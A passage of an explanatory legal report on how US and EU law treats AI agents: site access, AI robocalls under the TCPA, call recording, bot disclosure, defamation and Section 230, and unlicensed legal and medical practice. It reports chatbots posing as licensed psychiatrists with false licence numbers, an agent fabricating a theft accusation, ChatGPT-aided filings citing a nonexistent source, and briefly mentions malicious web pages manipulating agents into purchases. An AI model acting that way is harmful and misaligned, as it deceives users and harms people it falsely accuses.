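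Goldman asks whether the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* implies that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, who operated the software, or whether *RMG* instead shows how Amazon could win on other legal theories. The second reading is better because the Ninth Circuit ruled only on the meaning of access in two anti-hacking statutes. RMG also did more than supply software. In Goldman's account, it relayed ticket requests through many of its own internet addresses to make them hard for Ticketmaster to block, whereas Perplexity had the user's browser send the requests.

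The harm was also different, because a broker who uses a program to buy 200 concert tickets leaves 200 fewer for fans, while a Comet user who buys a dishwasher leaves other customers no worse off than if the user had bought it by hand. Congress later dealt with the ticket problem in the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which bans bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The ban applies equally to an AI agent and doesn't depend on who accessed the website.

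### User choice and the owner's control

Supporters of Perplexity see the Assistant as part of the user's browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) considers the Ninth Circuit's decision legally and technically right because users operate the tool. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed with Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, and three other organisations, had urged the court to reverse the injunction. In another brief, summarised in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, the Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage public-interest journalism and research. Reporters and academics also use automated tools to study websites, sometimes against the owner's wishes.

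Letting website owners exclude agents also raises a competition concern, because an owner that can exclude every rival agent can steer its customers towards its own. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistants. Perplexity has accused it of bombarding shoppers with advertising, which an agent can ignore. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block on Muse as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

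Amazon defends its position on grounds of security and an owner's right to decide who does business on its property. When it blocked Muse, it said that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Constantin reports that Meta had already said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

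The comparison is only partly apt, because a delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to the app's own customers, while Muse enters an account that Amazon's customer already has. The security argument is stronger, even though it failed against Perplexity on the evidence Amazon offered. An agent that stores passwords for millions of people attracts thieves, and a malicious web page can manipulate an agent into making a purchase. A shop that can't tell agents from people will find it harder to notice stolen passwords or manipulated purchases.

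A duty to identify agents would address much of this concern while burdening users little. But developers have good reason to resist it, since websites can easily block an agent that identifies itself. Goldman sees no easy answer. Contractual barriers could make people liable for everyday browsing, yet website owners need some legal power to fend off hostile attacks and are likely to claim more than they need.

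### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would address this conflict. It combines duties on access for agents, an FTC registry, and duties of loyalty that agents' providers would owe to users. It is not law, and accounts differ on whether Warner has formally introduced it. His ACCESS Act of 2019 took a similar approach to social media and would have let users delegate management of their accounts to third parties registered with the FTC.

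The combination makes sense, because each part would make the others more acceptable. A registry could let a shop check that an agent came from a known provider, and with a duty of access, providers would no longer have to hide their agents to avoid being blocked. A duty of loyalty would address providers' conflicts of interest, which access to every shop could make worse. Much would depend on the exceptions, because a platform that could turn away any agent it considered a security risk, without justifying the decision, would have almost as much control as Amazon has today.

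## Which rules apply when an agent phones, texts or posts?

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) generally requires a person's prior consent before an AI agent calls their cell phone or home line in an artificial voice. The Act applies easily to AI because the rule depends on whether the voice is artificial. An agent's posts fall under a mixture of disclosure laws, platforms' terms and defamation law, and no comparable statute covers everything it writes online.

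### What triggers the TCPA

The TCPA restricts calls that use an automatic telephone dialling system (an autodialler) or an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026) sets out the text. Except in an emergency, a caller who uses either technology to reach a cell phone needs the "prior express consent of the called party". For home lines, the statute restricts only calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. Both rules apply to "any person", so they cover private individuals as well as telemarketing companies.

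The Supreme Court narrowed the first trigger in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), which concerned login alerts that Facebook texted to a man who said he had no Facebook account. The Court held that an autodialler must be able to store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator. Most modern systems call numbers from a list, so they fall outside the definition. Troutman reports in *NICE WIN!* that a California federal court found in January 2026 that a click-to-dial system was not an autodialler, though the plaintiff had no lawyer and no expert examined the system.

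An AI agent that looks up repair firms and phones them doesn't generate numbers at random either, so the second trigger, which is enough by itself, matters much more. The rule on home lines doesn't mention autodiallers, although the defendant in a New Jersey case reported by National Law Review argued that a claim over unsolicited calls must fail without one.

A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 per violation without proving any loss. A court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly.

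### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary and "save" their votes for the general election. On February 8 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, released a ruling that the restrictions on artificial voices in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) cover AI-generated voices. In the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that such voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them".

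The ruling also rejects any exception for technology said to be equivalent to a live agent. An AI agent that listens, answers questions and negotiates a price is therefore subject to the same consent rule as a recording. The message must state at the start who is responsible for the call, and a sales call must also offer a way to opt out. These duties apply to outgoing calls, so a company can let an AI agent answer its support line without obtaining consent under the TCPA.

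The caller must identify the responsible person or business, but the ruling doesn't require the agent to say it is AI. Later in 2024 the FCC proposed a rule that would define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them (Federal Register, 2024).

More recently, the FCC has considered a waiver that would let political callers use AI voices in calls to cell phones without consent. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, requested it, arguing that the current rules are outdated and restrict free speech (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Under the waiver, each caller could make three calls in 30 days and would have 10 days to stop after being asked. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, objects that these limits would achieve little because so many campaigns and committees could each make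 three calls. The petition was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

### Courts can now disagree with the FCC

Until 2025 many courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding, because under the Hobbs Act only federal appeals courts can hear direct challenges to FCC orders. The Supreme Court rejected that approach 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, a district court hearing a civil enforcement case must now interpret the TCPA for itself, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".

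A company sued over an AI agent's calls can therefore argue that the FCC was wrong about AI voices, but it would probably lose. "Artificial voice" naturally describes synthetic speech. Even before the FCC's ruling, the Ninth Circuit said in *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023) that the term includes "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". *Trim* was about silent text messages, so the remark doesn't bind later courts, but it shows that judges can reach the FCC's conclusion without deferring to the FCC.

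The FCC's additions to the statute are more open to legal challenge. The agency's regulations require written consent for sales calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, but the statute requires only "prior express consent". In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that oral consent is enough.

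Radley Bradford gave a pest-control company a cell phone number when agreeing to a service plan. The company made 24 prerecorded calls, including some to schedule renewal inspections, and Bradford renewed the plan four times before suing. Maatman, Riley and Garippo report in *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* that Bradford claimed $1,500 per call, or $36,000, plus millions for other customers. The court found that Bradford had consented. TCPAWorld's *WRITTEN CONSENT* (2026) explains that Bradford had said the number was for the company to use, confirmed this in later conversations and never asked the company to stop calling.

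*Bradford* makes consent easier to obtain in those three states. A firm's AI agent could end one call by asking whether it may phone again next year, and a recording of the answer would be good evidence. But the firm must have consent before making a call that requires it, so the agent cannot phone a stranger to ask for permission. Elsewhere, written consent is still safer for sales calls, although *TCPA Tracker* (March–April 2026) reports that a Maryland federal court has also rejected the FCC's stricter standard.

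A person can also withdraw consent by any reasonable method. An AI agent should therefore recognise "please don't ring me again" as a withdrawal of consent and pass it to the system that chooses whom to call. Under a planned FCC requirement, a person who withdraws consent in response to one kind of message would withdraw it for all the caller's automated calls and texts, even on unrelated matters. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) delays that requirement until January 31, 2027.

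### *Howard v. RNC*: how the call begins

In October 2020 the Republican National Committee texted Jacob Howard a video of Ivanka Trump. The video downloaded automatically but played only if Howard tapped it. Howard sued over the recorded voice in the video, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for the committee in January 2026.

The majority accepted that a text message is a "call" and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice. But the statute makes it unlawful to "make" or "initiate" a call using such a voice. The majority read those verbs to refer to how a call begins, and this one began with written words and a silent video. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the majority had added a requirement Congress did not write.

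Commentators disagree about the decision's scope. Backman and Taub (2026), in *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*, conclude that a call may start with a live person and later play a recording. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) emphasizes the recipient's choice to play the video more. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting Howard, also treats that choice as central to the ruling in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026).

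The opinion supports the broader reading. It concludes that the two provisions cover prerecorded voices only "in the manner in which a call is begun". In one of its examples, a live caller asks whether the recipient will listen to a recording. In another, a live caller puts someone on hold and a recorded message plays without anyone asking permission. These examples were not the facts of the case, so a later court could decline to follow them, but the court based them on the same rule it used to decide Howard's claim.

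*Howard* offers little help to a business using an ordinary voice agent, because the agent speaks from the start of the call. It could help a business whose employee opens each call and then hands over to an AI agent. In the Ninth Circuit's nine western states, that business would have a good argument that it doesn't need consent under the voice provisions, especially if the employee asks before transferring the call. Having an employee merely press a button to start the AI voice would not be enough. The FCC had already ruled that a call is unlawful without consent if a human operator selects recordings to play instead of speaking, and *Howard* is consistent with that ruling because such a call begins with a recording.

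### When the agent sends a text

The Ninth Circuit held in *Trim* that a text message containing only words has no voice, and an agent that texts chosen numbers is probably not an autodialler. That leaves the national do-not-call registry, which protects people who have asked not to receive sales calls. They can sue if they receive more than one unlawful "telephone call" from the same business within 12 months.

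Courts disagree about whether a text counts as a telephone call in these lawsuits. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a call. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) notes that the decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and leaves state laws on texting intact. Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026) reports that an Arizona federal court had reached the opposite conclusion in April, in a case where the plaintiff complained of 350 marketing texts to a number registered since 2004.

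A business with customers in several states is safest assuming that texts are covered. Otherwise, its agent would have to apply different rules to customers who received the same message.

### Twenty calls and 20,000 calls

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to phone 20 appliance repairers for quotes, and a repair company tells its own agent to phone 20,000 households and offer a dishwasher service. Both agents speak in an artificial voice from the start of each call.

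| Question | The user's 20 calls | The company's 20,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Does the autodialler rule apply? | Probably not, because the agent looks up each firm | Probably not if the company uses a customer list, but yes if its system generates random numbers and dials cell phones |
| Does the voice rule apply? | Yes for repairers' cell phones, but generally not for business landlines | Yes for both cell phones and home lines |
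| Is there consent? | Arguably, if a repairer advertises a cell number for customers to call | Only from households that agreed beforehand, usually in writing |
| Does the do-not-call registry matter? | No, because the user isn't selling anything | Yes, though there are exceptions, including for recent customers |
| Minimum damages if every call breaks the voice rule | $10,000 | $10 million |

The user's legal position is weaker than it looks. Many repairers work alone and use a cell phone for business. A repairer who advertises that number has invited calls from customers, and *Bradford* suggests that agreeing to be contacted can count as consent to an artificial-voice call even if nobody mentioned the voice. But Bradford had dealt directly with the company that called, while the repairer has never heard of this user. A court could therefore treat the advertisement as implied consent, which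 the statute does not accept.

It may also be unclear who made the call. In a 2015 order, the FCC considered who physically placed a call and who else was closely involved. It found that the video-messaging app Glide was responsible for invitations it sent automatically to users' contacts. Users of the app TextMe were responsible for its invitations because they chose the recipients. A user who gives an agent 20 phone numbers resembles a TextMe user. If the agent picks the repairers and the developer's servers dial them, the developer looks more like Glide. A repairer would also have a practical reason to sue the developer, because it may have placed similar calls for thousands of other users.

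There is no such doubt about the repair company, which chose to run the campaign and stands to profit from it. Besides obtaining consent, it must generally call only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the household's time zone, and some states have stricter laws. Similar campaigns have already led to lawsuits. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in Texas against law firms accused of using AI-generated calls to find clients. In another, a Massachusetts man accuses a car dealership of calling him repeatedly to ask if he would sell it his car (Kalmowitz, 2026, *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls*).

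### Recording and analysing calls

Wiretapping laws can apply when a voice agent phones a repairer, because the agent has to capture the repairer's words and process them, often on the developer's servers, before it can reply. A human assistant can make the same call without recording anything.

The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one party to the call consents, so the user's consent is normally enough. California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call or any call involving a cell phone. A person whose call was unlawfully recorded can claim $5,000 per violation. California's Supreme Court has applied the law to calls that a business in another state recorded with Californian customers, so an agent's owner cannot avoid it by being outside California.

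A separate part of the California law bars outsiders from reading or learning the contents of a call in transit without all parties' consent. A participant in the call is not an outsider, but a company that supplies the participant's software might be. Some federal judges treat the supplier as an extension of its customer, like the maker of a tape recorder, if it only processes the call for that customer. Others ask whether the supplier could use the call's contents for its own purposes, such as training an AI model.

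In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California applied the second test and refused to dismiss claims over a Google product that transcribed customer-service calls and suggested replies to staff. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), another judge let wiretapping claims proceed against the developer of a voice agent that took phone orders for Domino's. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

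The capability test makes more sense for AI agents, because a developer may keep millions of conversations, whereas a tape recorder's manufacturer never hears the tape. Under this test, a developer also benefits from giving up any right to reuse the conversations. But the test does not solve the problem of the recording itself. The easiest remedy is for the agent to say at the start of the call that it is an AI assistant calling for a named customer and that it is recording the conversation. A repairer who keeps talking has probably consented to the recording, but this consent would come too late to count as the prior consent that the TCPA requires.

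### Laws that require a bot to identify itself

Since July 2019, California's bot-disclosure statute has prohibited using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The statute applies only if the purpose is also to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability.

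The statute defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An account that runs itself and praises a company's dishwashers would fit. An ordinary user's account where an agent occasionally posts probably would not, because the user still writes most of the posts. The word "online" also makes the statute a poor fit for phone calls. A user who lets an agent post an honest review does not intend to deceive anyone about its content.

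The European Union's rule applies regardless of intent. Article 50 of its AI Act, whose main disclosure duties have applied since August 2, 2026, requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The only general exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A natural-sounding agent that phones a repairer in Madrid should therefore identify itself as AI. Because the duty falls on the developer, it applies even if the user is a private individual.

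Article 50 has a separate rule for AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. A business or other professional user must disclose that AI wrote the text, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An agent that publishes articles about local politics without human review would need to label them. An online review of one repair visit probably would not need a label. A company that lets its agent reply to customers must still consider the first duty. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

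### Platforms' rules for automated accounts

Platforms can require disclosure where the law does not. X's developer policy requires automated accounts that use its programming interface to show what they are and who is responsible for them. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, does not let bots register their own accounts, but it allows a "machine account" if a human accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what the account does.

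These rules are easier to enforce than California's statute, because a platform can suspend an account without proving an intent to mislead. They also help with attribution. If an agent posts a false accusation through a GitHub machine account, the victim can point to a contract that makes a human responsible for the account, if GitHub can identify that person. Terms that only ban agents are less useful to the victim, because they give the platform a reason to delete the account but don't require anyone to pay compensation.

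### Who publishes an agent's defamatory post?

Suppose the agent in the repair errand posts a review saying that the repairer stole a ring from the user's kitchen. No ring is missing. The agent found a news report about a different tradesperson with a similar name and added it to the review. The user had asked for "an honest review" and never saw the text.

In US law, a defamation claim generally requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, publication to someone else, fault, and harm to reputation. Calling the repairer overpriced would usually be an opinion, but accusing the repairer of theft is a factual claim. That accusation is so serious that many states presume harm to reputation when the speaker is at fault.

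A user can publish a statement without having written it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law, defines publication to include negligent as well as intentional communication. The user gave the agent access to the account and told it to post, so a court could easily treat the user as a publisher. The developer is a harder case. Its model composed the accusation and its servers may have sent it to the review site, which is more than a word processor does. But the developer did not choose the subject or decide to have a review written.

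The level of fault a victim must prove depends partly on who the victim is. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person must prove at least negligence to recover damages in a case of public concern, and many states apply that standard more widely. The repairer could argue that it is careless to let software publish accusations without reading them first. That argument is strong when the user could have reviewed a single paragraph in a minute. A public official or public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Actual malice is much harder to prove if no human knew of the statement.

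One of the first US rulings on AI defamation, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), shows how a developer can defend itself. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon found out that this was false and did not publish it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl already knew. It also held that Walters had not proved negligence, actual malice or recoverable damages.

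The first of those grounds would be much weaker for an agent's post. A reader of a review site has not accepted ChatGPT's terms or seen its warnings, and has good reason to think that a real customer is describing a real theft. The ruling on negligence helps developers more, because OpenAI could point to its efforts to reduce errors and warn users. But a developer that lets an agent publish automatically may need to do more, such as checking accusations of crime before they go online.

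A German case more closely resembles an agent posting publicly. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, claimed on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. German law allows a court to prohibit a false statement without finding fault, so the result does not show that xAI would have lost a claim for damages in the US.

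### Does immunity for hosts help?

The review site is well protected. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may not be treated as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider", which means any person or entity responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The site hosted the review but did not supply the accusation of theft, so the repairer cannot hold it liable for defamation. The result is the same when an agent writes the text, as long as the words come from someone other than the site.

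The user might try the same defence by arguing that the developer's model provided the accusation. This argument has some basis, because section 230 protects users as well as companies, and courts have applied it to people who repost others' words. But a person who asks for a review and has it published in their own name looks much more like someone who helped to create it. It would also be strange if the developer could then say that the user was the real author, because the repairer would have no one to sue.

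A developer's claim to immunity is even weaker. Federal appeals courts generally deny section 230 protection to a company that materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. When an AI model generates a false accusation of theft that appears in neither the user's instructions nor any source, the developer's product has supplied the unlawful part. The developer has a better argument if the agent accurately repeats a false accusation from the user or a news site. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said they did not intend it to protect companies from claims over what their generative AI produces, though a court would give more weight to the words of the statute than to what they said decades later.

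A platform that runs its own agent can therefore be a host for some posts and a content provider for others. If a user's agent accuses the repairer of theft on X, section 230 protects X. If Grok composes the accusation and posts it from its own account, the company behind Grok would have to argue that someone else provided the words to claim the same protection.

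## Can an AI agent do work that requires a professional licence?

No US state licenses AI agents to practise law or medicine. An agent can still draft a lawsuit or suggest a diagnosis, but a person or company behind it may then be practising without a licence. Illinois has banned AI therapy, while Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against a company whose AI renews prescriptions.

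### How licensing laws work

A licensing law usually forbids any person to practise a profession without a licence, and defines practice by what the person does. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a valid licence. A court can order an offender to stop even if no patient has been harmed.

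Applicants for a professional licence typically need a degree, a passing exam result and a clean record. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, an insurer pointed out that OpenAI has shown ChatGPT can pass a bar exam, but that no US jurisdiction has admitted it to practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*).

The word "person" in licensing laws generally includes companies, so a company that offers an AI agent's services can break the law even though the agent cannot. The company often can't get a licence itself. Illinois, for example, has banned corporations from providing legal services to customers since 1917 (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Stockbrokers, investment advisers and drivers need registrations or permits under separate rules.

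### Who is practising?

Suppose the wrong dishwasher part has flooded the user's kitchen, and an AI agent helps them recover the cost of a new floor. Who is at legal risk depends on who offers the help and to whom.

| How the agent is used | Who may be practising law unlawfully |
|---|---|
| The user asks a general-purpose agent to prepare the user's own claim | Possibly the developer, but not the user, because people may represent themselves |
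| A website sells AI help with flood claims, using another company's model | The website's operator, as the deployer, and possibly the developer |
| A law firm lets an agent advise its clients without checking the advice | The firm's lawyers may face discipline for poor supervision or for assisting unauthorised practice |
| The user has the agent draft claims for the neighbours | The user, and possibly the developer |

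The case against the website's operator is stronger than the case against the model's developer, because the operator chose to sell legal help. A developer whose model answers questions on every subject can more plausibly argue that it only supplied a tool.

Lawyers can use AI if they take responsibility for the result. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers must understand the limits of the AI they use and check its output to the extent the task requires. A New York City Bar Association committee concluded in August 2026 that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

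### Legal information and legal advice

Definitions of the practice of law are broad. The Texas statute covers preparing court documents and managing a case for a client, as well as any out-of-court service that requires legal skill or knowledge, such as advising someone or drafting a will. Read literally, the statute might cover a knowledgeable friend's advice about a lease.

Courts narrow such definitions by distinguishing general information from advice about a particular person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of Norman Dacey's book *How to Avoid Probate!*, which offered forms and instructions but no individual advice. An agent that explains the small claims limit does much the same as the book. If it reads the user's repair invoice, recommends suing the parts shop instead of the repairer and drafts the complaint, it is doing what a client would pay a lawyer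 to do.

In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the seller of a bankruptcy program had practised law without a licence. Customers typed in their details, and the program selected the legal exemptions that would let them keep their property. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri let a similar claim against LegalZoom go to trial, reasoning that a human had programmed the software to apply Missouri law to customers' answers. The case settled. The LegalZoom reasoning is harder to apply to an AI model, whose developer may never have written a rule about Missouri law, but *Reynoso* was based mainly on the service customers received.

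Texas chose a different approach in 1999, after a federal court banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer. The legislature exempted software that clearly states it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then lifted the ban. A chatbot that drafts a will might qualify for the exemption. It is less clear whether an agent that also negotiated with the parts shop and filed the lawsuit would qualify.

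### The FTC's order against DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its legal features. A final order in January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also banned the company from advertising its service as equal to a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

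The order concerned deceptive advertising and did not decide whether DoNotPay had practised law. Proof that an AI service performs as well as a lawyer would support the company's advertising, but it would also help a state bar argue that the service practises law.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. According to Kalish's summary of the insurer's allegations, she uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked if she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT answered that she had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to prepare a motion to reopen the case.

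Nippon sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on March 4, 2026, seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. The complaint counts 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements in Dela Torre's first lawsuit, before Dela Torre brought a second, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. At least one filing cited a source that did not exist. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Nippon's case in May, and it was still pending in October.

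OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and also argues that it predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon alleges. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, but software can help a litigant without intending anything. OpenAI's argument about intent responds to the claims of interference and abetting. It is a much weaker answer to the licensing claim, because people can practise law unlawfully without knowing that they need a licence.

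OpenAI has a better defence to the licensing claim. Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself, and she decided what to file. OpenAI argues that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Kalish answers that a friend who gave the same help without a licence would clearly have broken the law. That comparison is strongest for drafting court papers, which many courts treat as the practice of law even when it is unpaid.

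Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff, because licensing laws mainly protect clients and Nippon was the opposing party. In 2023 a federal judge in southern Illinois dismissed a law firm's unauthorised-practice suit against DoNotPay because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay harmed it. Nippon can at least cite its legal bills as harm. It relies on Illinois's older statute on unlicensed individuals, though Kalish considers the 1917 ban on corporate practice more clearly applicable.

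A ruling for Nippon could affect many people. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing service Character.AI, on May 1, 2026. One character, Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When a state investigator mentioned feeling sad and empty, Emilie brought up depression and offered to book an assessment, according to Michigan Public (2026). The chatbot also allegedly claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. The state is seeking an injunction to stop such claims.

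The company could argue that users understand a role-playing character to be fictional. That argument is less convincing because the character offered an assessment to someone describing real symptoms. Pennsylvania's statute also helps the state, because it covers an attempt to offer medical services as well as treatment itself.

White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that chatbots on five services besides Character.AI also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. In some cases the journalist had to write a description to create the doctor character, which would give those companies more reason to blame the user.

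Some states have passed or proposed laws against AI systems posing as licensed professionals. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers and deployers from using terms that falsely imply that the AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional. A New York bill would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

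### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. The Act prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed individual conducts it. After a hearing, the state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. If each session counted, 1,000 chatbot sessions could expose the provider to penalties of up to $10 million.

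A therapist in Illinois, unlike a lawyer, cannot make an agent's conversations with clients lawful by supervising them. The Act forbids therapists to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may also schedule appointments and keep notes, but the client must consent in writing before a therapist uses AI for such support in a recorded or transcribed session.

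A product sold as an "AI therapist" clearly falls under the ban. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because the Act defines therapy to include services that "improve an individual's mental health", which could describe a comforting conversation after a bereavement. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, but a chatbot that responds to one person's troubles does not closely resemble a self-help book.

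By November 2026, seven US states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

### Utah's prescription sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while the state waives or does not enforce particular rules. This is useful when a rule requires a licence that only a human can hold. Utah created its AI sandbox in 2024, and its best-known participant is Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that neither state nor federal law normally allows this. Utah can waive only its own rules, but the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

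The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed in October 2025 for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. The state promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for prescription renewals by its AI. It makes a similar promise to doctors who are named as the prescriber but never deal with the patient, which suggests that they would otherwise risk discipline. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

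The AI can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label.
2. The system checks the details against a national prescription database.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health.
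4. It approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

Under the agreement, doctors review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review decisions after prescriptions are sent, and then they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a 10% sample in the second phase.

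The state published five months of results while the pilot was still in its first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. For every 1,000 requests, the AI therefore recommended about 22 renewals that neither doctor approved. Doctors also considered 31% of the AI's clinical referrals overly cautious.

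These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic. The 97% figure also favours the AI, because a second doctor could overturn an objection but did not recheck renewals that the first had approved. The state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

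*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has since added pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems have joined the programme. A sandbox can only postpone the legal problem, because Doctronic will need a new waiver or a change in the law once the agreement ends. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a proposal in Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

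### Do these rules protect patients or professionals?

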